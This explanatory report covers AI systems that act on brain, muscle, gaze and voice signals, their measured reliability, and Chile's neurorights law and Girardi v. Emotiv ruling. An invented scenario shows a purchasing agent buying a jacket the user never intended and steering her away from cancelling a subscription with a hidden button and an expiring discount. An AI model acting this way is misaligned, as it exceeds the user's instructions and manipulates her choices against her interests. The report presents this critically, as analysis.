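# Regulating AI systems that act on biometric and physiological signals of intent

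## What does it mean for an AI system to act on a bodily signal of intent?

Some AI systems measure a person's body, infer what the person wants or feels, and act on that inference. For example, a man who can no longer speak forms a sentence in his mind, and a computer opens a website. A headband picks up a sleeper's brain waves and plays sounds in response. Someone wearing glasses looks at an icon and pinches two fingers together, and the app opens. Each of these systems starts from a bodily signal, meaning any measurement of the nervous system, eyes, voice, face, muscles, heart or skin from which a system infers a mental state.

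The best-known examples are brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that turn brain activity into commands for a computer or machine. Much of the work on them aims to help people with paralysis or other severe neurological conditions. Consumer companies have since adopted the idea, using sensors that need no surgery, and in 2026 some companies began connecting such signals to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that privacy law may not be enough to regulate such systems, because it mostly controls who can see data and does little about a system that nudges the person it is measuring. Assessing that argument requires examining each law separately, with some understanding of how these systems work.

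### What the sensors measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined electrical activity of many nerve cells. Other sensors outside the skull measure the brain's magnetic fields, or use near-infrared light to track changes in blood oxygen. None of these methods requires surgery, but the signal is weak, and muscle movements easily contaminate it. Electrodes on the surface of the brain or inside it give a much cleaner signal, but implanting them requires an operation that risks infection and tissue damage. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) weigh these risks against the gain in signal quality. EEG is already in consumer products such as sleep headbands. Implants that decode speech are still experimental, though some participants now live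 with them. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who used one independently every day for two years.

Surface electromyography (sEMG) measures, through the skin, the electrical activity of muscles and the nerves that drive them. The muscles that bend the fingers are mostly in the forearm, so a band at the wrist can detect a pinch, even one too slight for an onlooker to notice. Meta sells such a band with its Ray-Ban Display glasses. In August 2026 the company opened early access to a feature that turns the muscle signals of handwriting into text. Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026) presents the feature as a way to use AI silently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that Meta's wristband does not decode the brain directly, although the muscle activity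 it measures is closely linked to the brain's motor commands. This matters legally because several laws protect "neural data", information produced by measuring nervous-system activity, but differ on whether the nerves of the arm count. Those nerves belong to the peripheral nervous system, which connects the brain and spinal cord (the central nervous system) to the rest of the body.

An eye tracker is usually a small camera, often with an infrared light, that follows the pupil and computes where the person is looking and for how long. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* that Meta's VR glasses, due in spring 2027, use the eyes as the cursor and the fingers as the mouse button. Using the fingers to select makes sense because people look at many things they don't want to open.

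A microphone records both what a person says and how they say it, including their pitch, loudness, pace and pauses. Voice assistants on phones and glasses act on the words, but a program can use the same recording to estimate whether the speaker is tense or tired.

A smartwatch can measure heart rate with an optical sensor on its back, which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. That amount varies with each pulse of blood. Skin-response sensors, which some Fitbit watches have carried, measure how easily a tiny current passes between two points on the skin, and sweat makes it pass more easily. Both readings rise with arousal, whether the cause is fear, delight or climbing stairs. Because they also carry no words or gestures, they are poorly suited to giving commands and are mostly useful as evidence about a person's state, often alongside other sensors. Bhattacharjee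 and colleagues mention a research project that recorded EEG, facial expressions and skin response together to try to predict how a person will respond to things.

### From a raw signal to an action

Chen and colleagues divide the path from sensor to device into five steps, which a spelling system of a type they discuss can illustrate. The user faces a screen on which each letter flickers at its own rate. When she stares at one letter, activity in the visual part of her brain begins to oscillate in time with its flicker.

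1. Electrodes at the back of the head record the voltage.
2. Filters remove electrical noise, blinks and muscle activity. If they do this badly, the device may move when the user meant nothing.
3. A program reduces thousands of voltage readings to a few informative numbers, here the strength of the oscillation at each candidate rate.
4. A decoder, which is a machine-learning model, maps those numbers to a letter.
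5. The letter appears on the screen. The user sees whether it is the right one, corrects it if not, and over time learns to produce a clearer signal.

The decoder in step 4 has to learn its mapping from examples. Traditionally, these are recordings of the user attempting known commands, made in calibration sessions. The sessions are long and need repeating because brains differ and the signals drift. Newer models start from recordings of many people. Developers hide parts of the recordings and train the model to fill them in, which teaches it general patterns, and then adapt it to a new user with little or no extra data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite one such model, BrainWave, which was trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings. But calibration sessions also teach the user what the system responds to, and a decoder that works without them can respond to signals she does not know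 she is giving.

Decoders of this sort typically produce a probability for each intention on a list, including the possibility that the person intends nothing. For a wristband that might be 0.90 for a pinch, 0.04 for a swipe and 0.06 for nothing. Some rule then has to turn these numbers into an action, or into no action, and the simplest rule is a threshold. Suppose that a correct action is worth *B* to the user, that a mistaken one costs her *C*, and that doing nothing is worth zero. If *p* is the probability that she intends the action, then acting pays on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

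*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The threshold is 0.5 when a mistake does about as much harm as a success does good, as with opening the wrong app, and 0.95 when the harm is nineteen times the benefit. The maker chooses *B* and *C*, usually by setting the threshold directly, and a maker that earns a commission on every sale has a reason to set it lower than the buyer would. The calculation also assumes that predictions given a probability of 0.90 are right nine times in ten, which only testing can establish.

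### Commands, inferred states and predictions

A person gives a deliberate command when they produce a signal in order to make the system act. The signal can be a pinch, an imagined movement, or a sentence formed silently for a decoder to pick up.

When a system infers a person's state, such as interest, stress or hesitation, the person is not addressing the system. NeuroChat, an AI tutor that Chen and colleagues describe, computes a learner's engagement from the strength of three bands of brain waves and makes its material simpler or more complex to match. The learner has not asked for a simpler text. She might welcome it, or she might just have looked out of the window for a moment.

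A predicted intention is a guess about what someone is about to want or do, made before she has expressed it and perhaps before she has decided. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider a paralyzed person whose robotic arm responds both to her conscious intentions and to preparatory brain activity she is unaware of, which makes her reach more fluent. They worry that the same access would let a system steer a choice within milliseconds, before the person notices any influence. Their concern is about systems that someone could build. They write that current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts and that consumer EEG headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus.

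A software update can change a device from acting on a user's command to acting on an inference about what the user wants. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, runs a clinical study called VOICE for people who have lost their speech. Participants used to press a button to start and stop the decoding. According to Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, the system now infers from neural activity when the person wants to speak, and switches the decoder on and off by itself. This is a considerable gain for someone who can barely move. The sentence is still a command, but the system now starts decoding based on an inference.

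### Four stages, and two directions of action

A law can take hold of such a system at four stages:

- **Collection**: a sensor records the signal.
- **Inference**: software derives from it what the person wants, feels or is about to do.
- **Use**: someone, or some program, relies on the inference in a decision about the person, for instance to treat her as willing to buy.
- **Action**: the system carries something out, such as a click, a payment, a message, a warning or an electrical pulse.

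The stages don't always occur together. An employer might buy stress scores and use them to decide on promotions without any machine acting on anybody. A wristband could process its signal immediately, erase it within a second, and still trigger a purchase, in which case a rule about storing or selling data would barely apply.

An AI system can act for a person by carrying out what it infers she wants, such as typing her sentence or ordering her groceries. It can also act on her, changing her body, her surroundings or her choices. The same hardware can do both. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* reports on a stroke patient whose CorTec implant stimulated his brain to help him recover movement and also let him control a computer by thought. CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first documented case of the combination.

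A system can also act on a person in a closed loop, in which it measures her, acts on her, measures the effect and adjusts, with no human decision in between. (Engineers use "closed loop" more loosely, for any BCI that shows users the result of their commands.) Bhattacharjee and colleagues give the FRENZ and Elemind sleep headbands as consumer examples. Both monitor EEG in real time and play sounds meant to alter brain activity. Because a sleeping person cannot approve each adjustment, she can only approve the general arrangement beforehand, and it matters a good deal how well she understood it.

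### An agent in place of a cursor

For most of their history, BCIs have controlled simple things such as a cursor, a speller or a robotic arm. At the end of October 2026, Neuralink demonstrated one that controls an AI agent. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes how a participant named Kenneth, who has had ALS for seven years, silently says "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. An agent running on Grok, the AI model from another of Musk's companies, then takes over the computer screen; in the demonstration it went to YouTube. Neuralink's engineers built this and seven other features in 72 hours while staying at the participant's home. This was a company's demonstration with one user, not a product, but the speed of development suggests that once a decoder produces usable text, attaching an agent is comparatively easy.

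The Chinese report also explains why using an agent is more appealing than steering a cursor. Steering a cursor takes dozens or even hundreds of small instructions for one task, and the person has to watch the screen throughout. With an agent, the person expresses one intention and the software works out the steps. The number of electrodes and the speed of decoding limit how much a person can express through an implant, but an agent can do more with each expression without extra electrodes.

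Watching the cursor is tedious, but it also lets the user catch errors early. A user who sees the cursor drift left can push it right before much is lost. But if a decoder misreads one sentence and an agent turns it into forty operations, the user may first learn of the mistake from a confirmation email. The agent can also add its own errors. Chen and colleagues warn that language models produce plausible falsehoods, which do more damage when one action builds on another. They consider the objection that users would have to supervise the agent constantly, through an interface with little room for feedback. They answer that agents can report how confident they are and request clarification when an input is ambiguous. This is sensible, but answering each question takes some of the effort that the agent was supposed to save, so commercial designers will feel pressure to have it ask fewer.

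The right threshold for recognizing a signal also depends on what the signal triggers. A maker may have set the threshold for a pinch that opens an app, where an error is trivial. If the same pinch is connected to an agent with a credit card, an error is much more serious, but the decoder still applies the same threshold because it has no information about the action that follows.

A general agent may also act without any command. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem: an assistant that is always present must decide whether the situation calls for anything at all, and if so whether to act, ask, keep watching, wait or hold back. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. In its account, the assistant works under a standing mandate, a general permission that the user gives in advance and can revoke, instead of a fresh instruction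 each time. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority to act for her, but a different party, such as the vendor, may have the power to shut the agent down. The paper also points out that the assistant can only estimate the user's condition, never observe it directly. Such an assistant could therefore spend a user's money based on a permission she gave earlier and an estimate of her current condition.

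In consumer products, the agent is coming first and the bodily signals later. Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, plans travel, books reservations and orders groceries, with partners that include OpenTable and Ticketmaster. Buying is an ordinary part of what it does. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, notes that customers who want Meta's new pocket device for talking to the agent have to ask their agent to buy it. Meta told its September conference that it was working to bring Muse to its AI glasses, and Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, pictured a wearer having it book a flight while out jogging. Muse does not appear to have launched on the glasses by early December. The VR glasses due in spring will combine eye tracking, finger gestures and spoken requests to an AI agent. In these plans the user still speaks or signals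 to the agent on purpose, and Meta has not announced an agent that buys something because the user's gaze lingers on it.

### The wristband, the glasses and the purchasing agent

The following product is an invented example that combines parts companies sell or have announced. It lets readers compare how very different laws apply to the same facts.

A woman wears a wristband that reads sEMG and glasses with an eye-tracking camera and a microphone. One company makes both devices and runs the decoder, which it trained on recordings from many people. The decoder turns muscle activity, gaze and voice into short statements with probabilities, such as "wants this item, 0.82", and passes them to an agent that a second company operates. The agent can browse the web, send messages from her accounts and pay from an account in her name. When she set it up, she accepted a default setting that lets it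 spend up to $150 at a time without asking again. The second company set the agent to treat any wish with a probability above 0.80 as an instruction.

On Monday she looks at a pair of running shoes on a web page and pinches her fingers, the gesture she has learned for "buy". The agent orders the shoes for $120. She has given a deliberate command, and the agent has acted on her behalf.

A shopper looks at a jacket for six seconds, returns to it twice and murmurs "nice". Her fingers tense slightly, well short of a pinch. The decoder scores her desire for the jacket at 0.82, and the agent buys it for $140. She had been wondering whether her sister would like it. Engineers would call this a false activation because the system acted when she did not intend it to, even though every component worked as designed.

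On Thursday she starts to cancel a subscription and hesitates. The decoder infers from her voice and wandering gaze that she is stressed and undecided. The agent moves the cancel button off the first screen and shows her a discount that expires in two minutes. She keeps the subscription. Although the agent has bought and sent nothing, it has acted on her by changing her choices at a moment it picked using her own signals.

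The sensors collected the same kinds of data on all three days, under the same consent.

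## How reliably do these signals show what a person wants?

Reliability depends mostly on whether the person is trying to give a command. Laboratory systems now recognize most deliberate commands correctly. The evidence that systems can read a feeling or a wish from someone's face or voice is much weaker.

In the main experiments on commands, the researchers know what each participant intends because they gave the instructions. The words "thumb tap" appear on a screen, the participant taps, and the software either detects a tap or doesn't. A woman looking at jackets online gets no such prompt, so nobody can check the decoder's guess against a known answer. Prompted tests are good for counting commands that a system misses or confuses, but poor for counting false activations, because the participants spend most of the session giving commands.

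### Gestures read at the wrist

*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to build an sEMG wristband that works immediately for a new user. This is hard because wrists differ, and so does the way people put on the band. When the team trained separate decoders for 100 people, 98% of them did better with their own decoder than with anyone else's. The team solved this by training one general decoder for each task, using recordings from up to 6,627 people.

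They then tested the decoders on people with little or no experience of using one. Seventeen moved a cursor by bending the wrist, 24 navigated a grid with finger gestures, and 20 wrote words in the air. Everyone completed every trial. The band identified gestures correctly 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the gesture. It was least accurate for pinching and holding with the index finger, which it misidentified as a middle-finger pinch 5.7% of the time. Some of these errors were the participants' own, since people also mixed up actions when they used an ordinary game controller. They were faster with the controller, completing 1.45 actions per second compared with 0.88 with the band.

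Supervisors coached the participants behind these averages during practice, and a few during the test, with advice such as to swipe faster. Twenty minutes of a person's own handwriting data improved the median result by 16%, and the people for whom the general decoder worked worst gained the most. The training data came from able-bodied people, and Kaifosh and Reardon say it is unclear whether the decoders will work for people with motor disabilities.

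Someone kneading dough or gripping a steering wheel uses the same forearm muscles as someone making a click gesture, but doesn't want to click anything. A regulator would therefore want to know how many clicks a muscle-sensing band registers during an hour of ordinary life, which a test of prompted gestures doesn't measure.

### Silent speech and a mental keyword

Researchers once had some reason to think that a speech implant would not pick up private thoughts. In 2023, *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* argued that imagined speech probably bypasses most of the brain's speech-motor regions, where implants detect attempts to talk. If so, the position of the electrodes would itself keep the user's thoughts private.

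That protection turned out to be weaker than hoped. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people whom ALS or a stroke had left with little or no intelligible speech. Inner speech looked like a fainter version of attempted speech, and so did silent reading and listening. In one woman, a classifier picked out which of seven words she was hearing 92% of the time, compared with 80% for words she was trying to say aloud. (Guessing would give 14%.)

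Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder transcribed them in real time. Their word error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words intended, were 14%, 24% and 33% with a vocabulary of 50 words. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and their rates were 26% and 54%. An agent acting on such a sentence would often work on a request the person didn't intend. Constantin reports a better result, 99% accuracy, for the UC Davis implant, but it comes from one practiced user and doesn't predict how a new user would do.

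The team also tested whether the implants picked up inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce. One participant memorized a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. People often remember such a sequence by repeating something like "up, right, up" to themselves, and the researchers could decode each position in it better than chance. They couldn't when she memorized a single arrow, or when the same movements appeared as a line drawing, which she could remember as a picture. In another task, two participants counted colored shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. When participants thought freely about things like a favorite quote, the output was mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences, though they say better recording technology might make that possible.

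A device that acts on speech therefore needs some way to tell a command from a passing thought, and the team tried two. For implants that decode attempted speech, they retrained the decoder on examples of inner speech labeled as silence. In tests on recordings, not in live use, it then mostly ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. For implants that decode inner speech, they added a mental keyword, "chittychittybangbang", and the system produced nothing unless the user thought it before a sentence.

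One participant tried the keyword in 80 trials, half with it and half without, and the system responded correctly in 79 of them (98.75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93% to nearly 100%). The result is promising, but 40 trials without the keyword are too few to distinguish a system that unlocks by mistake once in a hundred times from one that does so once in ten thousand. That difference would be very large over a day of continuous inner speech. Neuralink's silent "Hey Neuralink", shown in October 2026, works on a similar principle, so the same question about mistaken unlocking applies to it.

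### How rare errors add up over a day

The false-activation rate matters because a device that checks for commands often can make many errors even if each check is rarely wrong. Suppose a wristband checks for a command once a second for eight hours, or 28,800 times. The wearer gives 200 real commands, and the band detects 95% of them. On each of the other 28,600 checks, it has a 0.1% chance of detecting a command that the wearer did not give. On average, the band would detect 190 real commands and about 29 false ones, so about 13% of its detections would be false.

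- Intended actions: 200 × 0.95 = 190
- Unintended actions: 28,600 × 0.001 = 28.6, or about 29
- Share of actions that were unintended: 28.6 / (190 + 28.6) = about 13%

The band is right on 99.87% of its checks, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. Yet roughly one in eight of its actions is unintended, because moments without a command far outnumber moments with one. Detecting 99% of real commands would lower the unintended share only to 12.6%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would lower it to 1.5%.

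Whether it is tolerable for 13% of actions to be wrong depends on what the actions do. By the threshold rule given earlier, a system that takes 190 right actions for every 28.6 wrong ones benefits its user on average only if the harm from a mistake is less than about 6.6 times the benefit of a success. The harm from opening the wrong app is well below that limit, but the harm from sending a private message to the wrong person is probably above it.

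A confirmation step with a 1% error rate would wrongly block 1% of the intended actions and wrongly let through 1% of the unintended ones. Each day, about 188 intended actions would remain, along with 0.29 unintended ones, or roughly one every three and a half days. The unintended share would fall to 0.15%.

This result assumes that the confirmation step's errors are independent of the band's, which may well be wrong. If the wearer confirms with a second pinch while she is still kneading dough, the movement that caused the false command can also confirm it. If half of the false activations happen in situations like this, and the confirmation always goes through in them, about 14 unintended actions still occur each day and half of the benefit is lost.

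| | Intended actions per day | Unintended actions per day | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 190 | 29 | 13% |
| Confirmation, independent errors | 188 | 0.3 | 0.15% |
| Confirmation, half of the false activations confirm themselves | 188 | 14 | 7% |

A designer can make the errors more independent by using a different channel, such as a spoken "yes" after a pinch. The user also has to keep paying attention. In this example she would face about 219 requests a day, and the 1% error rate would no longer hold if she approved them out of habit. Asking only before payments, messages and other high-stakes actions would reduce the number of requests.

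A system can also detect signs that the user has noticed a mistake. A January 2026 review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues had a decoder adjust itself using the brain's response to errors. Over six hours with 10 participants, this raised accuracy by about 20%. Such a signal could help a decoder improve or prompt an agent to undo an action. But it arrives after the action, so it can't replace asking for confirmation before an irreversible one.

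### Why a feeling is weaker evidence than a command

Software that reads emotions has no deliberate command to detect. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) wrote the standard review of the evidence on faces, *Emotional expressions reconsidered*. They concluded that software used on job applicants might detect facial movements but does not detect their psychological meaning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019). A camera can establish that someone is scowling, but not whether she is angry, concentrating or facing the sun.

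Drawing on the review, Horiuchi (2026) states in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that facial movements sometimes accompany emotions, but that the evidence does not support treating a particular expression as a reliable, specific sign of an emotion across contexts. For anger, reliability is how often angry people scowl, and specificity is how rarely people scowl when they aren't angry. A system needs both to infer anger from a scowl.

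Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a later experiment in which researchers used machine learning to compare the facial expressions of professional actors, who might be expected to produce the clearest ones. The actors portrayed the same emotion with many different expressions, and similar expressions did not reliably stand for the same emotion. Better cameras would not solve this, because the relation between faces and feelings is itself unreliable.

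The 2019 review covered faces, but voices raise the same difficulty. A person may speak loudly and quickly because she is angry, or because she is on a noisy street and late for a train. A voice system would have to tell these cases apart in the places where people will use it, and a good score on actors' recordings wouldn't show that it can.

A signal that does correlate with a mental state may still be of little use for making decisions about one person. Horiuchi cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their old Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with the people's own ratings at 0.29 on average, which, squared, means they accounted for about 8% of the variation. That might be useful to an advertiser who addresses a million people and only needs to do slightly better than chance, but it would be a poor basis for spending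 one person's money. Current models may well be more accurate than those two, but they would need to be far more accurate to be relied on for that purpose.

There is also a problem with the direction of the inference. Researchers usually measure how often a signal appears when a person is in a certain state, whereas a system has to estimate how likely the state is when it sees the signal. To get from one to the other, it needs to know how common the state is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a shopper lingers on 80% of the items she wants to buy and on 20% of those she doesn't, and that she wants to buy one item in 50. The probability that she wants an item she lingers on is then

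(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = about 7.5%.

Lingering makes it nearly four times as likely that she wants the item, but more than nine times out of ten she still doesn't want it. The same reasoning applies to brain scans. Horiuchi explains that activity in a brain region does not by itself show which mental process is occurring. The inference also depends on how selectively the region responds and how likely the process was to begin with.

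Even a perfect measure of desire would not show what a person intends, because she can want a jacket and have decided not to buy it, perhaps to save money or wait for a sale. Intending to buy it requires having decided to do so. Asking an agent to buy it is a further step, since she might prefer to do it herself. In the invented example, a score of 0.82 for "wants this item" might be an excellent estimate of how much the shopper liked the jacket, but the second company was wrong to treat it as an instruction to buy.

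### When a copilot helps to choose

A system can make up for a weak signal by using other information about what the person is probably trying to do. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this approach with three participants without paralysis and one man who could not move his legs, all wearing EEG caps. The man attempted to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, or kept still, and a decoder turned the resulting EEG signals into cursor movements. A second program, the copilot, tracked the cursor's path, estimated which target he was heading for, and pulled the cursor toward it.

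With the copilot's help, he hit 4.3 times as many targets per minute. (The published version's abstract, as quoted by Special Education Today, gives 3.9.) Most of the gain came at the end of each movement. After first touching a target, participants typically needed another 4.74 seconds to settle on it without the copilot, and 0.05 seconds with the copilot.

In the robotic arm tests, the copilot used a camera to find colored blocks on a table, and the arm automatically picked up a block once it came within 2.54 centimeters, without a command from the user to grasp. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), reports that when the paralyzed participant was asked to move one particular block to one particular place, he succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. In a longer task with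 four blocks, where he could correct mistakes, 93% of the blocks ended up in the right place, and he typically took about six and a half minutes. The university's announcement, UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), mentions the six and a half minutes but not the 10 successes in 32 trials.

The results also come from people whose signals the researchers could decode. They tested two other volunteers with paraplegia for a day but did not continue with them, because their EEG did not respond strongly enough to the attempted leg movements. Chen and colleagues estimate that 15% to 30% of users cannot gain reliable control of a BCI, even after long training. Performance also varied within one person, and the team could not train a good decoder for the paralyzed participant on a day when he had severe phantom pain. In Science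 Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández notes that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not simulate daily life.

Fernández also says that the AI helps without taking control away from the user, but Lee and colleagues warn that sharing control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. The worry is small in their cursor test, because the copilot did not know which target the researchers had assigned and had to get that information from the participant. The worry is greater for everyday choices, because some options are much more common than others and a copilot can learn which.

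In one of their examples, a person has just typed a query into a search engine and will probably want to press "search". Suppose she wants to do so 19 times out of 20 and otherwise wants to close the page. A copilot that ignored her brain signals and always pressed "search" would be right 95% of the time. Now suppose the copilot does use her signals, and one of them is three times as likely if she wants to close the page as if she wants to search. The odds in favor of "search" fall from 19 to 1 to about 6 to 1, or 86%. The copilot still presses "search", although the only evidence that came from her on this occasion favored closing the page. It will be right most of the time, but its mistakes will fall mainly on the occasions when she wants something unusual.

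A purchasing agent with a record of what its user normally buys could behave in the same way. It might reorder her usual running shoes in response to a faint twitch, and the order history would look the same as if she had pinched. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that users cannot directly observe how a system interprets their signals, so she would have trouble showing that she had not pinched. To establish whose choice it was, and so perhaps who should pay for the return, an investigator would need a record of the decoder's estimate before the agent combined it with its own predictions. The investigator could then rerun the episode with random noise in place of her signals. If the agent still ordered the shoes, that would show that her signals had very little effect on the purchase.

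## What does Chile's constitutional protection of brain activity cover?

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to include brain activity in its constitution. Congress added a paragraph to Article 19 No. 1, which protects life and physical and psychic integrity. The new paragraph, published in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate the use of such technology in people and to protect, in particular, brain activity and the information that comes from it.

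The five senators who proposed the change in October 2020 aimed to protect mental integrity against advances in neurotechnology, according to Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024). The final paragraph is broader. It doesn't mention neurotechnology, so it covers technology in general. It also doesn't define brain activity, set a rule on consent, impose a penalty or designate a regulator.

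It is also unclear whether the signals from a wristband are information that comes from brain activity. They arguably are, since signals from the brain make the forearm muscles contract. But the same is true of the muscles used in typing and walking, and the senators presumably didn't mean to give constitutional protection to keystrokes. The text contains no criterion for separating protected signals from ordinary movement, so a court would have to set one.

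Some Chilean lawyers doubt that individuals can enforce any right under the paragraph until a statute is passed, because its second sentence is addressed to the legislature. The Supreme Court took a different view in the first case to reach it.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

Guido Girardi, the first-named sponsor of the amendment, bought an EEG headset called Insight from Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and received it in March 2022. The Corte Suprema de Chile (2023) recounts that he accepted Emotiv's terms when he opened a cloud account and again when he linked the headset to the company's software. His free license did not let him export his recordings, which Emotiv stored in its cloud.

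He then filed a protection action, a fast procedure for people who believe someone has violated certain of their constitutional rights. He argued that Emotiv had exposed him to risks such as hacking, re-identification and the sale or reuse of his brain data, and that it kept data for research even after a user closed the account. He asked the courts to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling the headset until it did, and delete his data.

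Emotiv answered that he had expressly consented and had never tried to withdraw it. It called the risks hypothetical and common to any online service that handles personal data. It added that the research data were anonymized, which under Chilean law made them statistics rather than personal data.

The Santiago Court of Appeals ruled against Girardi in May 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed it on August 9. The Supreme Court called the new paragraph a direct mandate of protection, even though Congress had not passed the statute that the paragraph requires. It also rejected the argument about anonymized data. An existing law on research with human subjects requires prior, express and informed consent, and the court held that customers don't give this by accepting a product's terms. Emotiv needed separate consent that stated the purpose of the research.

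The court held that the authorities had to examine a device like Insight before allowing its sale and use, because the brain's electrical activity used to be wholly private and doctors were the ones who measured it. It ruled that Emotiv had violated both Girardi's right to psychic integrity and his right to privacy by selling Insight without that examination and without all the relevant permits.

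The orders were more modest than this reasoning. The court told the Institute of Public Health and the customs authority to evaluate the headset and take whatever measures the law required. It told Emotiv to delete everything the company had stored from Girardi's use. The court did not itself order a new privacy policy or a halt to sales.

Bravo Alliende (2024), in *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas*, discusses the referral to the two authorities as a question of how far judges should defer to expert agencies. The deference was odd because the Institute had already told the lower court that Insight needed no authorization. Only the customs service had found that an import certificate was missing.

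The order to delete also fits poorly with Emotiv's defense that its research copies were anonymized, because if they were, the company could no longer tell which ones were Girardi's. The court did not address this. Garcés Ramírez's *Protección de datos neuronales* credits the ruling with some innovations but also finds omissions that have led to criticism and doubt. One gap is that the court required separate consent for research without deciding whether Girardi's clicks were valid consent to ordinary recording.

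The case also did not test what happens when a system acts on brain data. According to the court, the headset only records brain activity, although Cornejo-Plaza (2024) describes Emotiv as a seller of "neuroenhancement products", which might suggest that the headset changes the brain. Nobody claimed that Emotiv had drawn a false inference about Girardi, made a decision about him or influenced him, so the court had no reason to rule on those issues. Chilean judgments also bind only the parties, so another company could argue these points afresh.

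### The missing statute and the delayed data law

The senators' companion bill was meant to supply the detail. The thesis *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383* identifies it as Boletín 13.828, on the protection of neurorights and mental integrity. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critique of the 2023 ruling by Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, still lists the bill as pending, and it does not appear to have become law since. Chile's government also sent Congress a general AI bill in May 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, and would regulate them whether or not they use brain signals.

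Congress passed a new data protection law, Law 21.719, which was due to take effect on December 1, 2026. Large companies wanted a delay because the agency that was to enforce the law did not yet exist, though it should have been running by June 1 (Marusic, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, 2026). In November, Congress voted to move the date to October 15, 2027 (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) describes the postponement as ready to become law. Under an earlier draft, the delay would leave companies' substantive duties unchanged (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). The older Law 19.628, which Girardi relied on, is therefore likely to remain the governing statute for most of another year.

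Chile's new law, *Ley Núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024), does not mention neural data. Its list of sensitive data includes health data, biometric data and data on a person's "biological profile". Whether a brain or muscle signal belongs to one of these categories has large consequences.

- **Biometric data** must allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. An iris scan that unlocks a phone qualifies. A camera that follows the same eye to see which jacket its owner likes does not, unless it also identifies her.
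- **Health data** face a much stricter rule. Even with the person's express consent, a company may process them only for purposes that Chile's health laws provide for. Selling jackets is presumably not one of them.
- **Biological-profile data** fall under the same rule. The law's examples are genetic, proteomic and metabolic data, which describe the body's chemistry. The list is open, so a court could add EEG, but the examples don't point that way.
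- **Other personal data** need only an ordinary legal basis, such as consent, a contract or the company's legitimate interests.

A shopping agent cannot lawfully use an EEG recording that counts as health data, but it may not need consent if the recording is ordinary data. It would be strange for so much to depend on a classification that the legislature left unaddressed three years after promising special protection for brain information.

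### The purchasing agent under Chilean law

If the woman with the wristband and glasses lived in Chile, the new law, once in force, would apply even if both companies were abroad. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behavior there.

The law defines profiling to include automated processing that predicts a person's preferences, interests or behavior, which clearly covers the decoder's score of 0.82 for the jacket. It also gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them significantly. An unwanted $140 purchase probably qualifies, since it takes her money under a contract she never meant to make.

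The companies would invoke the exceptions to this right, which does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her or if she gave prior and express consent. They would point to the setting she accepted, which lets the agent spend up to $150 without asking. She could reply that consent must be informed and specific about its purpose, and that she agreed to quick purchases, not to purchases triggered by tense fingers. If she lost that argument, she would still be entitled to an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision. But none of this clearly requires the agent to ask before it buys.

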